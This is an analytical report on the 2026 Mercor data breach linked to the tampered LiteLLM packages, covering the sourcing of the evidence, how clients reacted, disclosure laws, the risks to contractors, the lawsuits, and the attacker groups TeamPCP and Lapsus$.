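Dozens of articles cover the breach, which can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because many repeat the same few statements and some omit a caveat. The Next Web wrote that Mercor "subsequently found" that about 4 TB had been exposed, although the figure came from the thieves. Nolan, who works at Fortune, mentioned "unconfirmed reports circulating online" that clients' datasets might have been compromised. Biometric Update then attributed the possibility to Fortune and dropped the word "unconfirmed".

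Hausfeld's complaint of 21 April gives the same breakdown of the 4 TB, but it relies on public reporting, so it isn't independent support for the figure. Lawyers file such complaints before they have seen the other side's records. If the case goes ahead and a court orders Mercor to hand over its logs, later filings could be some of the best evidence available.

Secondhand accounts sometimes get basic facts wrong. Mercor wrote about the sensitive data of its experts and said that the impact on customers was very limited, but teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information* reports that Mercor said the incident compromised the sensitive personal data of "its clients and customers".

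Two sources support the claim that Meta paused its work with Mercor. The Next Web, Mint's *Zuckerberg's Meta reportedly pauses work with Mercor after $10 billion Silicon Valley* and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) all reported the pause in early April, but they count as one source because all three relied on Wired, which had spoken to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The second source is a Meta spokesman, who confirmed the pause to the Wall Street Journal on 22 April, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA*.

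The table leaves out articles that only repeat others and lists the main statements in order of date.

| Date in 2026 | Who said what | Interest | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 March | LiteLLM: attackers published two tampered versions, probably by way of Trivy | Regaining programmers' trust | How the tampering happened, but not which users lost data afterwards |
| 31 March | Mercor: the LiteLLM attack affected it | Limiting alarm and pointing to a shared cause | That Mercor was a victim |
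| By 31 March | Lapsus$: it has about 4 TB of Mercor's data | Payment or a sale | Through its samples, that it probably had some real files |
| 2 April | PyPI: the tampered versions were available for 2 hours 32 minutes | Showing that it dealt with the attack well | How long programmers could download them |
| 1–21 April | Plaintiffs: Mercor exposed contractors' records | Damages | What contractors say Mercor kept, but the size of the theft only at second hand |
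| 22 April | Meta: it has paused its work and is investigating | Protecting its secrets and reputation | What Meta did |
| 25 June | Mercor's statement: very limited impact | Keeping clients and contractors | That there was some impact on both groups |
| 25 June | Mercor's letter: an intruder downloaded personal data | Meeting a legal duty without adding to its liability | That the theft happened, and the dates of access |

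### Whether the intruder took training material

The sentence about customer information is the most important part of Mercor's statement for a client. By calling the impact "very limited", Mercor concedes that there was some. It does not define customer information, which could be anything from a list of contacts to a complete set of rubrics.

The explanation that many clients use their own platforms is reasonable but partial. OpenAI and Anthropic have both built platforms for managing data work. If a contractor writes and grades tasks entirely on a client's servers, an intruder at Mercor would need a separate login to reach that work. The explanation does not cover clients whose work was on Mercor's own systems, and Mercor has not named them.

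A client's own platform may not hold everything about a project either. TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages* reports that Mercor's help pages list Slack (chat), Airtable (tables) and Notion (shared notes) among the tools that projects can use. Suppose the property lawyer from the earlier example wrote lease questions on the client's platform but asked about the grading in a Slack channel that Mercor ran. Without any of the finished tasks, the thief might still learn which answers the client wanted marked down, how many lawyers it was hiring and when it needed the work.

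On the public evidence, the intruder probably took some information about clients' projects. The samples seemed to include Slack data and tickets, and the screenshots that plaintiffs say the breach exposed could also show clients' tasks. However, nobody has publicly identified a client's project in the samples, so the messages may have been about routine matters such as payroll or IT support. It is not known whether the intruder took working datasets, rubrics or RL environments.

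Mercor says that it gave each customer the findings specific to it, but none of them has published what it learned.

### What the clients did

Meta reacted most strongly. Wired described its pause as indefinite, and the spokesman's confirmation on 22 April leaves no reasonable doubt that the pause happened. The evidence that Meta later ended the relationship is weaker. teiss reports that Meta said it had done so as part of a security review, but does not quote the company. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) also reported in July that Mercor had lost its work with Meta because of the breach. No first-hand statement from Meta about ending the work has turned up.

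Meta's pause is weak evidence of whether the thieves had its training material. A careful client would stop work before it knew the answer, since continuing could put more files at risk. Ending the work permanently looks more serious, but Meta also owns 49 per cent of Scale AI, a competitor of Mercor, so it had somewhere else to send the work and a financial interest in doing so. Meta might have left because it found a serious loss or because it no longer trusted Mercor's security.

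The Next Web reports that OpenAI told reporters it was investigating but had not paused its projects. OpenAI did not respond to a Wall Street Journal inquiry later in April, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Journal. The Next Web's opening summary mentions an investigation at Anthropic, but further down the article says only that Anthropic had not publicly commented on its exposure, so the investigation is unconfirmed. The article says, without naming a source, that Google "is also understood to be assessing" the breach.

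In June, Mercor claimed that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. This seems to conflict with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab or Meta had not yet left. Still, Mercor's large revenue from makers of foundation models in the first half of 2026 suggests that most of its big clients stayed.

That is mild evidence against a catastrophic loss. The clients received findings that the public has not seen, and one might expect a developer that learned its grading methods were for sale to react as Meta did. But leaving would not have brought any files back. Few vendors can supply as many specialists as Mercor, and several developers had already moved work away from Scale the year before. A client could have lost something valuable and still decided that staying was better than changing vendors again.

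### Established, claimed, disputed and unknown

Most of the established facts come from people describing their own systems or conduct. The larger claims about the theft come from the thieves, and the question that matters most to developers is still unanswered.

| Status | Point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Attackers published two tampered versions of LiteLLM on 24 March 2026 | LiteLLM and PyPI |
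| Established | An intruder had access to some of Mercor's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded contractors' personal data | Mercor's letter |
| Established | The breach had some impact on client information | Mercor's statement, which calls it "very limited" |
| Established | Meta paused its work with Mercor | Meta's spokesman |
| Claimed | The thieves took about 4 TB | Lapsus$; the samples support some Slack data, tickets and recordings, but not the total |
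| Claimed | The intruder entered with a stolen Tailscale login | Hartman, at second hand |
| Claimed | The breach exposed more than 40,000 people | A plaintiff's complaint |
| Claimed | Meta ended its work with Mercor | teiss and Dina |
| Disputed | How long the tampered versions were available | LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes and PyPI 2 hours 32 minutes; the download count favours PyPI |
| Disputed | How serious the loss was for clients | Mercor calls the impact very limited, while The Next Web, drawing on Wired, reports that training methods may have leaked |
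| Unknown | When Mercor discovered the intruder, and how many people's records the intruder took | Mercor has published neither |
| Unknown | Whether anyone paid a ransom | No reliable confirmation |
| Unknown | Whether the intruder took prompts, rubrics, RL environments or project instructions, and which clients they belonged to | Mercor gave its findings to clients privately, and no client has published them |

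## What vendors must disclose, and the harm to contractors

Mercor told its contractors about the theft in a letter that anyone can now read, but it gave each client its findings in private. The law explains much of this difference. Breach-notice laws generally make the loss of contractor records public, with several exceptions that keep some losses of personal data private. A private company can generally keep quiet about the loss of a client's training material without breaking the law.

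### State breach-notice laws

All fifty US states require companies to notify residents when an intruder acquires certain personal information about them. The company that owns the information must notify the residents, and a company that only stores it must notify the owner. A data vendor owns its contractor records, so it must notify its contractors itself.

The laws protect a short list of data, which varies by state. Massachusetts covers a name combined with a Social Security number, a driver's licence or state identity card number, or a financial account number. California also covers passport and tax numbers, medical information, logins with their passwords and some biometric data. California counts a photograph as biometric data only if the company uses or stores it for facial recognition. The theft of a recorded interview might therefore not trigger the law, even though the theft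 of a passport scan from the same folder would.

The published copy of Mercor's breach letter leaves blank which records the intruder took. Massachusetts law required a notice only if those records included a number on the state's list, so the intruder probably took at least one resident's listed number, unless Mercor filed out of caution. Massachusetts also publishes yearly lists of breaches, showing how many residents each one affected and which kinds of number it exposed.

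Since January 2026, California has given companies 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected, with extra time if needed to determine its scope or restore their systems. Massachusetts requires notice "as soon as practicable", with no fixed number of days. Mercor dated its letter 87 days after the intruder's last known access, but it may not have missed a deadline, because it had emailed contractors about the incident in early April and California's exception may apply.

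Several states put companies' breach filings online. California posts sample notification letters for breaches that affect more than 500 residents. The Maine Attorney General keeps a register with dates and numbers, and one entry concerns a law firm that lost Uber drivers' data in 2023. The intruder got in on 23 January, the firm noticed 38 days later, on 2 March, and it wrote to the people affected on 31 March. Only ten of them lived in Maine, but that was enough for the dates to appear in the register. Mercor has not published the date on which it discovered its intruder. If it notified anyone in Maine, the register should include that date.

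Most state breach-notification laws exempt encrypted data, and many let a company skip the notification letters if it concludes that misuse is unlikely. A contractor in Nairobi or Manila is not a resident of any US state, so may get no letter.

A company can also break the law by concealing a breach. In a 2017 statement, *2016 data incident*, Uber's chief executive admitted that the company had known since late 2016 that the names and licence numbers of around 600,000 US drivers had been stolen. Uber had paid the intruders $100,000 to delete the data and keep quiet. In 2022 a federal jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a government investigation.

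### Rules for investors, privacy regulators and AI safety officials

Lawmakers wrote the other main rules with different readers in mind, and most of the reports stay with the authority that receives them.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state breach-notice laws | The owner of the data | Loss of listed kinds of personal information | Residents, and often the state's attorney general; commonly within 30 to 60 days where there is a fixed limit | Letters or register entries in some states |
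| SEC rule on cyber incidents | Companies with shares listed in the US | An incident that matters to investors | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), within four business days of deciding that it matters | The whole filing |
| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The organisation that decides how the data is used | Loss of any personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | A data protection authority within 72 hours, and the people themselves if the risk is high | Usually nothing, unless a recipient talks |
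| CIRCIA, the US federal incident-reporting law | Larger companies and some others in critical infrastructure, once a final rule is in force | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | The cybersecurity agency CISA, within 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | No individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest AI models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
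| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models | Safety incidents much like California's | A state office, within 72 hours | No register of incidents |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed its safety chapter and make the most capable models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | The EU's AI Office, within five days for a cybersecurity breach | No individual reports |

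The SEC's rule is the only one in the table that could force a company to tell the public about stolen training material as such. It covers incidents on a supplier's systems as well as the company's own. Alphabet or Meta would have to report a theft at a data vendor if a reasonable investor would think it important, and so would Innodata, a vendor listed on Nasdaq. Mercor and Scale AI are private companies, so the rule does not apply to them.

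A large client could often decide that such a theft was too small to report. Five thousand tasks would cost $5 million at $1,000 each, a price within the range that Barber and Denain's interviewees gave. Alphabet's annual revenue is around $400 billion. The SEC also expects companies to consider damage to their competitive position, which would matter more if a thief had taken the client's method. But the client makes that judgement first, and outsiders seldom hear about it if the client decides not to report the theft.

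Disclosure rules for investors can also miss serious harm to other people. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents in which AI systems caused harm with the SEC filings of the companies behind them. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of risk either before the incident or in its next regular filing. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2 per cent of the incidents. Most of the incidents were not data thefts, so these percentages do not apply to data theft, but the reason for the gap does, since a stolen passport may seriously harm a contractor without affecting the company's share price.

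GDPR protects far more than the American lists, because it treats any information about an identifiable person as personal data. A contractor's email address beside the word "cheating", as in Scale's open spreadsheets, would count, and so would a recorded voice in a client's dataset. A vendor that lost the recording might have to report the loss, but would not have to tell the public what the client was training its model to do. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline for reporting a breach to authorities from 72 hours to 96, and requiring those reports only when the risk to people is high.

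CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, imposes no duty to report until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026, so the duty did not exist when the intruder entered Mercor's systems. Whether a vendor must report a later breach depends on whether the rule is in force by then and whether it covers data vendors. Even if a vendor must report, the law exempts its reports from freedom of information requests.

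The AI laws focus on models. California's SB 53 lists the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Rubrics are not weights, and their theft is very unlikely to injure anyone. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it close to SB 53.

The EU code comes closest to covering training material. A lawyer could argue that the theft of RL environments built for an unreleased model is a serious cybersecurity breach involving that model. But the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. The EU's AI Act separately requires makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, but those reports also go to the authorities and not to the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues note.

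A private vendor that loses rubrics containing no personal data therefore has no general duty to tell anyone, even the client. The client has to rely on its contract, which may set a deadline for notice. The vendor still cannot lawfully deceive its investors, so if it is raising money, it may have to tell them about a serious theft, but it can do so privately.

### How Uber's notices exposed part of the Fireworks breach

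A client's duty to notify people can make a supplier's breach public, as happened with Fireworks AI in late 2026. Fireworks runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). It holds other companies' datasets much as a data vendor does, though it is not one.

Fireworks discovered an intrusion on 6 October and published a bulletin about it that month. The company at first said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or personal information, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*. A second intrusion followed on 23 October through a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack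 in Weeks* (2026) reports that Fireworks wrote to customers on 9 November. In an updated bulletin that day, Fireworks acknowledged that the thieves had also taken datasets and incomplete models from a limited number of accounts.

Uber's letters to its drivers are dated the next day. Uber did not name the breached provider in them but confirmed by email that it was Fireworks, according to Gil's *Hackers Stole Thousands of Uber Drivers’ Data Through an AI Startup*.

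The filings gave details that only Uber and Fireworks had known. Infobae's *Uber avisó a casi 150.000 conductores que hackers robaron datos* (2026) summarises the one in Iowa. On 7 October, the intruder used Fireworks' stolen credentials to enter cloud storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks' work, which held images of driving licences and the text extracted from them. Uber's alerts were running but did not go off, because the credentials were valid and the data moved along a permitted route. If the published dates are right, the intruder reached Uber's data a day after Fireworks discovered the breach and two days before Fireworks warned Uber.

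Reporters first added up the figures from three states and got 7,870 people affected by the Uber breach. Hindustan Times' *Uber confirms hackers stole US drivers’ personal information in third-party breach* cautioned that this was not a national total. Uber's filing in Oregon later gave 149,346, about nineteen times as many, so an early count from state registers is best read as a minimum.

The public knows exactly how many drivers had their licences stolen, but much less about the stolen models and datasets. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports from the updated bulletin only that these belonged to certain customers. The public cannot tell how many unfinished models the thieves have or who was building them.

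Other customers identified themselves, including the software company Notion. Fireworks contacted Notion on 2 November, and the thieves were initially believed to have taken only synthetic test data. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the stolen files might include real customer records, and two days later Notion had a confirmed list, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. The records were conversations with Notion's AI from fewer than 1 per cent of workspaces, and most of the conversations could not be traced to a user, as Arghire (2026) reports in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*.

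Clients sometimes disclose more than they have to. In November 2025 OpenAI announced a breach at Mixpanel, which analysed how developers used OpenAI's website. The thief took names, email addresses and approximate locations but no passwords or government identity documents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach*. Most US state laws do not require notification letters for data of that kind.

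### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI had handled an earlier intrusion differently. In early 2023 a hacker stole details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, The New York Times reported in July 2024. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

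Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, hinted at the intrusion in a podcast shortly before the story appeared. He called it a "major security incident", but unnamed company sources told the Times that the hacker had reached only the forum, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI breach is a reminder that AI companies are treasure troves* (2024).

By that account, OpenAI probably broke no notice law. It was a private company, the forum apparently held none of the personal data that would require a breach notice, and the AI safety laws did not yet exist. The public learned of the breach more than a year later, and only because people were willing to talk to a reporter. The hacker broke into the developer itself, but a vendor could lose a channel full of grading advice in the same way and likewise have no duty to disclose it.

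### What thieves can do with contractor records

The clearest documented misuse in these cases came from the Fireworks breach and hurt software users, not contractors. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, had given Fireworks a key to some shared storage. An attacker used the exposed key to copy records of coding sessions. Some of those records contained passwords or keys that opened other Cursor systems, according to Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension*.

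On 29 October the attacker put a tampered add-on in Cursor's online marketplace, where it stayed for about eleven hours. Up to 5,000 users received the add-on, which tried to install a backdoor on their computers. The stolen records were useful mainly because people had left passwords in them, and a contractor's chat messages could also contain passwords.

Nobody has publicly documented a comparable misuse of Mercor's contractor records. Mercor said it had found no evidence of fraud, and Uber said the same about the licences. But the two videos in the thieves' samples suggest that at least a few people have lost control of their recordings. The lack of reported fraud is weak reassurance, because people who find a loan in their name seldom know which company lost the number.

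Identity theft is the most familiar risk. A thief with a name, a date of birth and a Social Security number can try to open a credit card. Americans can block much of this with a credit freeze, which stops most lenders from seeing their credit file. Mercor offered contractors 24 months of credit monitoring, but it covers only one of the three big credit bureaus, and people had to enrol by 1 October 2026. A US adult passport lasts ten years and a Social Security number normally lasts for life, so both can outlast the monitoring. Alerts from an American credit bureau may be of little use to contractors abroad.

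Faces and voices are harder to protect because people can't replace them. A bank that opens accounts online may ask for a picture of an identity card and a short video of the applicant, then compare the two. A thief with a contractor's passport scan and recorded interview has material for both parts of the check. Twenty minutes of clear speech is also more than enough to train many voice-cloning programs.

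The same material could help an impostor get work at another data vendor, the kind of fraud that former Mercor employees suspected. A genuine passport and a convincing copy of its owner's face would make the impostor harder to catch. There is no documented case of this resulting from the Mercor breach.

A leaked list of who works on what could harm contractors even if it contained no identity documents. If it showed that a radiologist at a public hospital spends her evenings writing tasks for a medical AI project and is owed $1,800, a fraudster could pose as the vendor's payments team, name the project and ask her to "confirm" her bank details. Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, told ITPro after the Mixpanel breach that attackers can use even names, emails and rough locations to write convincing messages. A project name and an exact sum would make such messages much more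 convincing.

A spy could use the list to choose people to approach, such as an engineer at a defence company who knows a sensitive field and has not told her employer about her second income. The spy could offer her better-paid "consulting" or threaten to tell her employer. Performance notes would also help the spy, since a contractor labelled a cheat may be angry with the vendor or worried about money.

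### Monitoring software and other employers' secrets

Some monitoring programs take pictures of a contractor's screen at intervals, and plaintiffs say that the Mercor breach exposed such screenshots. The pictures can capture more than the vendor's project. Imagine a bank's programmer who grades code for a data vendor in the evening on the laptop she uses for her day job. A message from a colleague pops up, or she leaves the bank's code open in another window, and the program saves it. Suppose it takes a picture every ten minutes, she works 20 hours a week for 50 weeks, and one picture in 200 shows something from the bank. The vendor would then hold 6,000 pictures of her screen after a year, 30 of which contained her employer's information. (All these numbers are invented.)

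If a thief took those pictures, the bank might never find out. The vendor may not know what is in them, and state notice laws don't entitle the bank to be told about stolen code or business plans. The programmer might recognise the danger, but she could lose both jobs if she reported it.

The practice is also being challenged in Europe, where the privacy group noyb has filed complaints against Scale AI over how its Outlier platform tracks 900,000 workers, according to Euronews' *Зачем Big Tech знать, над чем вы работаете?* (2026). The complaints are allegations, but a regulator that takes them up could make Scale explain what it records and how long it keeps the data. The storage period matters because deleting pictures sooner leaves fewer for a thief to take.

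### The contractors' lawsuits

Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April 2026, the day after it confirmed the breach. They say Mercor failed to protect their records, and they want to bring class actions on behalf of everyone affected. Some also object to Mercor's monitoring and its alleged use of other companies' material in training, both of which predate the breach.

Mercor disputes the claims. None of the coverage discussed here reports a settlement, a judge's approval of a class, or a ruling on whether Mercor was negligent. The best place to check a case's status is PACER, the federal courts' online records system, which is open to anyone.

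Some of the claims could depend on whether a contractor's data has been misused or is only at risk of misuse. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the US Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm does not by itself entitle people to damages in federal court. In a 2018 case against the shoe retailer Zappos, the federal appeals court for California had accepted that the theft of sensitive data can create a risk serious enough to sue over. Contractors can strengthen their claims by showing harm that has already happened, such as hours spent replacing documents or the publication of a private recording. An agreement to settle disputes in private arbitration could also keep a contractor out of court, if Mercor's contracts contain one and the judge enforces it.

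A case that gets past these obstacles reaches discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The contractors' lawyers could ask for access logs, lists of downloaded files and internal messages, and could question Mercor's security staff under oath. They could learn when Mercor noticed the intruder, how many people's records it lost and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand.

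The investigators' report would be the most useful document, but Mercor might be able to withhold it. US courts protect some material that a company commissions because it expects a lawsuit. They have ruled both ways on reports by Mandiant, one of the firms that investigated the Mercor breach. In 2017 a federal court in California let the credit bureau Experian withhold a Mandiant report from the plaintiffs. In 2020 a court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand one over, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report even if it had not expected a lawsuit.

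Discovery is also less likely to show whether the intruder took the developers' training material, which is their main question. The contractors are suing mainly over their own records, so Mercor can object that a client's rubrics are irrelevant. The allegation about other companies' material gives the plaintiffs a better argument for asking about them, and they could also demand documents from the clients. But the clients would want to keep their methods secret, and a judge can restrict such documents to the lawyers and their experts.

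The public normally sees evidence only when a party files it with the court or uses it at a hearing. Even then, a company can ask the judge to seal trade secrets, though federal courts in California require strong reasons to seal evidence that bears on the outcome. Most data breach class actions that survive the early stages end in a settlement, and the public usually never sees the files the lawyers have read by then.

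## Who would want the data, and why

The public heard about the Mercor theft because an extortion group announced it. Other thieves could want the same files for different reasons, and most of them would keep quiet. The kind of thief also affects which files are stolen first and who might use them later.

### Five levels of attack

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, sorts attacks into five levels. The study is about the theft of finished models, but the levels describe an attacker's people, time and money, so they also apply to an attack on a data vendor.

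At level 1 of RAND's scale, the attacker is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. At level 2, one capable professional spends several weeks and up to $10,000, often looking for any easy victim. A level 3 attack is comparable to the work of ten experienced people over several months with up to $1 million, and RAND places well-known criminal groups and insiders at this level. Level 4 covers the ordinary operations of a leading intelligence service, with about 100 people, a year, $10 million and help that only a state can give, such as legal cover. Level 5 covers top-priority operations by the most capable states, with perhaps 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

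The levels rate single operations, and the same organisation can work at several of them, so an easy break-in does not rule out a highly capable attacker. An intelligence service capable of level 5 would have little reason to spend that much on files it could open with a stolen contractor login. Reading Scale AI's open documents took no skill, and the intruder at Mercor reportedly used a working login.

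### What each kind of attacker wants

Extortion groups want money. Identity documents and recordings are of little use for training a model, but they suit extortion well because their loss leads to notification letters, lawsuits and news coverage, which put pressure on the vendor to pay.

Sellers of stolen access collect working logins and may never open a client's files. They have to advertise the logins, but they have good reason to hide the vendor's name until someone pays, since a vendor that recognised itself in the advert would change its passwords.

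A rival developer wants a better model for less money. It would look for grading methods, exclusive tasks and lists of what its competitors are buying. It also has a lot to lose, because knowingly buying or possessing a stolen trade secret is a crime under US law. Hiring a competitor's staff is safer and can bring in much of the same knowledge. The lawsuits by Scale and xAI both concern people who changed jobs, and neither alleges that a developer or vendor hired hackers.

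A state intelligence service might want the same material for its own country's developers. It could also want early warning of what another country's models will be able to do, and personal records of experts it might recruit or blackmail, both of which are less useful to a company. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed the theft of background-check records on 21.5 million people. American officials blamed China, which denied it.

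Insiders want the data for money, a better job or revenge, and the vendor has already given them access to it. According to Forbes Hrvatska, former Mercor employees told Forbes that the manager of the company's Anthropic account had hired his own brother and father as "experts" and paid them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. The scheme was discovered in late December, when payments to contractors turned out to exceed what Mercor had billed Anthropic. Mercor says it recovered the money and that no client lost anything. Two sources said Anthropic did not know about the incident. The manager allegedly took money, not data, but someone in that job could normally open the client's project files.

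The suspected North Korean operatives at Mercor would be both insiders and state agents. The former employees said they were among the best programmers on the platform and that some worked 80 hours a week. One of the first suspects was a trusted project lead, whom Mercor dismissed after its fraud checks supported the suspicion. CzechCrunch's *Pád nejmladších self-made miliardářů světa*, which retells the Forbes story, adds that their projects showed them what training data American developers were collecting. They may have wanted only the wages, since North Korea has long placed remote IT workers abroad to earn foreign currency, but they would still have seen some of the clients' plans.

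RAND's own examples settle the levels for criminal groups, insiders and states in the table below. The other placements are judgements.

| Kind of attacker | Aim | Would take first | Gains by being known? | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group | Payment, and often attention | Identity documents, recordings, anything embarrassing | Yes | 3, or 2 for an opportunistic attack |
| Seller of stolen access | Resale | Passwords and keys | Its nickname does, but it hides the victim until the sale | 2 or 3 |
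| Rival developer | A better model at lower cost | Grading methods, exclusive tasks, plans | No | 3, if it hired professionals |
| State intelligence service | Help for developers at home, early warning, people to recruit | Plans, methods, contractor records | No | 4, or 5 for a top priority |
| Insider | Money, a new job or revenge | Whatever the job already opens | No | 3 |

### TeamPCP and Lapsus$

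Security researchers blame the tampering with Trivy and LiteLLM on a group called TeamPCP, which appeared in late 2025. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by a journalist who had been in contact with the group's alleged leader since June, the group plants hostile code in a tool that programmers use, steals credentials from those who install it, and then uses the credentials to tamper with the next tool.

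Accounts of TeamPCP's organisation differ. The Australian Federal Police call it a highly organised syndicate. Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told KrebsOnSecurity that it is a community of skilled individuals with no single operator. Charlie Eriksen of the security firm Aikido said that its motives mix money, disruption, attention and ideology, and that it is not a state actor. Help Net Security's *Two alleged TeamPCP hackers arrested over global supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that he also called the group "not especially sophisticated". He thought the danger came from how quickly it turned published techniques into working attacks. His description suggests level 2 for skill, but the group's size and stock of stolen credentials suggest level 3.

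TeamPCP both buys and sells access. In May 2026, after the code for its self-spreading program appeared online, the group offered $1,000 to whoever carried out the largest attack with it. The security firm Dataminr wrote that TeamPCP meant to buy any useful access the contestants gained. The people who use a stolen login may therefore not be the people who stole it.

A group using the name Lapsus$ offered Mercor's data for sale. The name became famous in 2022 after thefts from Nvidia, Microsoft and others, and a London court found in 2023 that two British teenagers had taken part. Anyone can use the name, so the 2026 group may have little in common with the original.

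Researchers inferred the link between TeamPCP and Lapsus$ from the groups' dealings. In spring 2026 the security firm Wiz said that TeamPCP was "explicitly collaborating" with Lapsus$, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Explores Ways to Exploit Stolen Supply Chain Secrets*. The security firm Flare later concluded in *Supply Chain Ransomware*, with moderate confidence, that TeamPCP supplies access to Lapsus$, which sells data, and to Vect, which locks victims' files for ransom. Its evidence includes a transfer of GitHub data to Lapsus$ for $95,000 and the Mercor breach itself, so using the partnership to explain that breach would be circular.

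According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, the strongest evidence linking TeamPCP's attacks to one another is an encryption key that appears in the hostile code each time. The code used the key to encrypt stolen credentials so that only the holder of the matching private key could read them. TeamPCP was therefore probably the first to read what its LiteLLM code collected. But an intruder who logs in to a vendor with a stolen password doesn't need that code, so the key cannot identify whoever entered Mercor's systems. Wiz thought the speed of the later break-ins suggested that the same people were responsible, though it could not rule out that they had shared the credentials with other groups.

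### The arrests in Australia

On 26 August 2026 police in Western Australia arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, on a combined 14 charges. The federal police said that TeamPCP's code may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations, and that the group had stolen over 500,000 credentials and at least 300 GB of data (Help Net Security). *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Australian broadcaster ABC named the men as Ruben Thomson and Louis Gaebler. Police allege that both were "principal participants" who received payment in cryptocurrency. US prosecutors in northern California also announced an indictment of Thomson for conspiracy and for obtaining information from a protected computer, ThePrint reports. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

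The arrests don't establish who broke into Mercor. The police declined to name any victims at the press conference, according to the transcript in ramimac.me's *AFP, FBI, and WAPF Joint Announcement* (2026). Commander Graeme Marshall said that the group could have used its access in several ways, including selling it to other criminals. An FBI official said that the bureau was investigating other people in several countries.

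The alleged leader had already told KrebsOnSecurity in July that he stopped working with TeamPCP in March, just before the LiteLLM attack, and that at least one other person had since taken over. He had an obvious reason to distance himself from the group's most damaging attack. He also claimed to have earned only about $20,000 in total, while one of the charges concerns criminal proceeds of 100,000 Australian dollars or more. But if he was telling the truth about leaving in March, the person who ran the LiteLLM attack may still be free.

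The police figure of 300 GB and the 4 TB that Lapsus$ claims to have taken from Mercor alone probably measure different things. The SANS Internet Storm Center uses the same 300 GB figure for the credentials TeamPCP stole, which would not include data that later intruders copied using those credentials. The police figure therefore neither supports nor undermines the 4 TB claim.

Better evidence may come from the seized devices. Police took about 100 TB of data from one address and had not finished reviewing it. Some of it could be ordinary files, and some may be unreadable, since Thomson also faces a charge of failing to hand over passwords. If the devices hold messages to buyers or copies of Mercor's files, a trial could show who else received the data.

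### What a claim of responsibility proves

A genuine sample proves that a group has some of the victim's files, but not that the group took them. Lapsus$ could have logged in to Mercor with credentials from TeamPCP, or TeamPCP could have copied the files and left the sale to Lapsus$. A third party could also have stolen the files and sold them to either group. Fortune (2026) wrote in April that it was unclear how Lapsus$ had obtained the data, and nobody has publicly explained it since.

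Criminal groups also have a reason to exaggerate their attacks, because a fearsome reputation makes the next victim more likely to pay. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, when Mercor confirmed its breach, AstraZeneca and Databricks, also named as victims in the same campaign, had not confirmed a breach.

Outside observers also attribute attacks to the wrong group. Many reports blame TeamPCP for the original Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading program that infected more than 180 JavaScript packages in September 2025. Eriksen says TeamPCP only copied the program later and nobody knows who wrote the original. The contest in May made such mistakes easier, since anyone could then attack with TeamPCP's code.

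A client can't reliably tell who holds its data from the name on a ransom note. A gang that wants only money might sell the files to an AI developer, and someone else might have copied them first.

### What a stolen copy is worth

Kannegieter reports that the asking price for a non-exclusive copy of Mercor's data was allegedly $1 million. Mercor was paying its contractors more than $1.5 million a day at about that time, according to a Business Insider report cited in Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). The price therefore equals about 16 hours of contractor pay.

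Later figures make the copy look even cheaper. Mercor had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026 and pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Contractor pay therefore comes to roughly $2.3 million a day, so $1 million would cover less than 11 hours of it.

At the older rate, contractor pay comes to about $550 million a year, so if the thieves had only 1 per cent of a year's work, contractors would have received $5.5 million for it. Kannegieter similarly reasons that if the thieves have a substantial share of Mercor's projects, contractors may have been paid many times the data's price to produce it.

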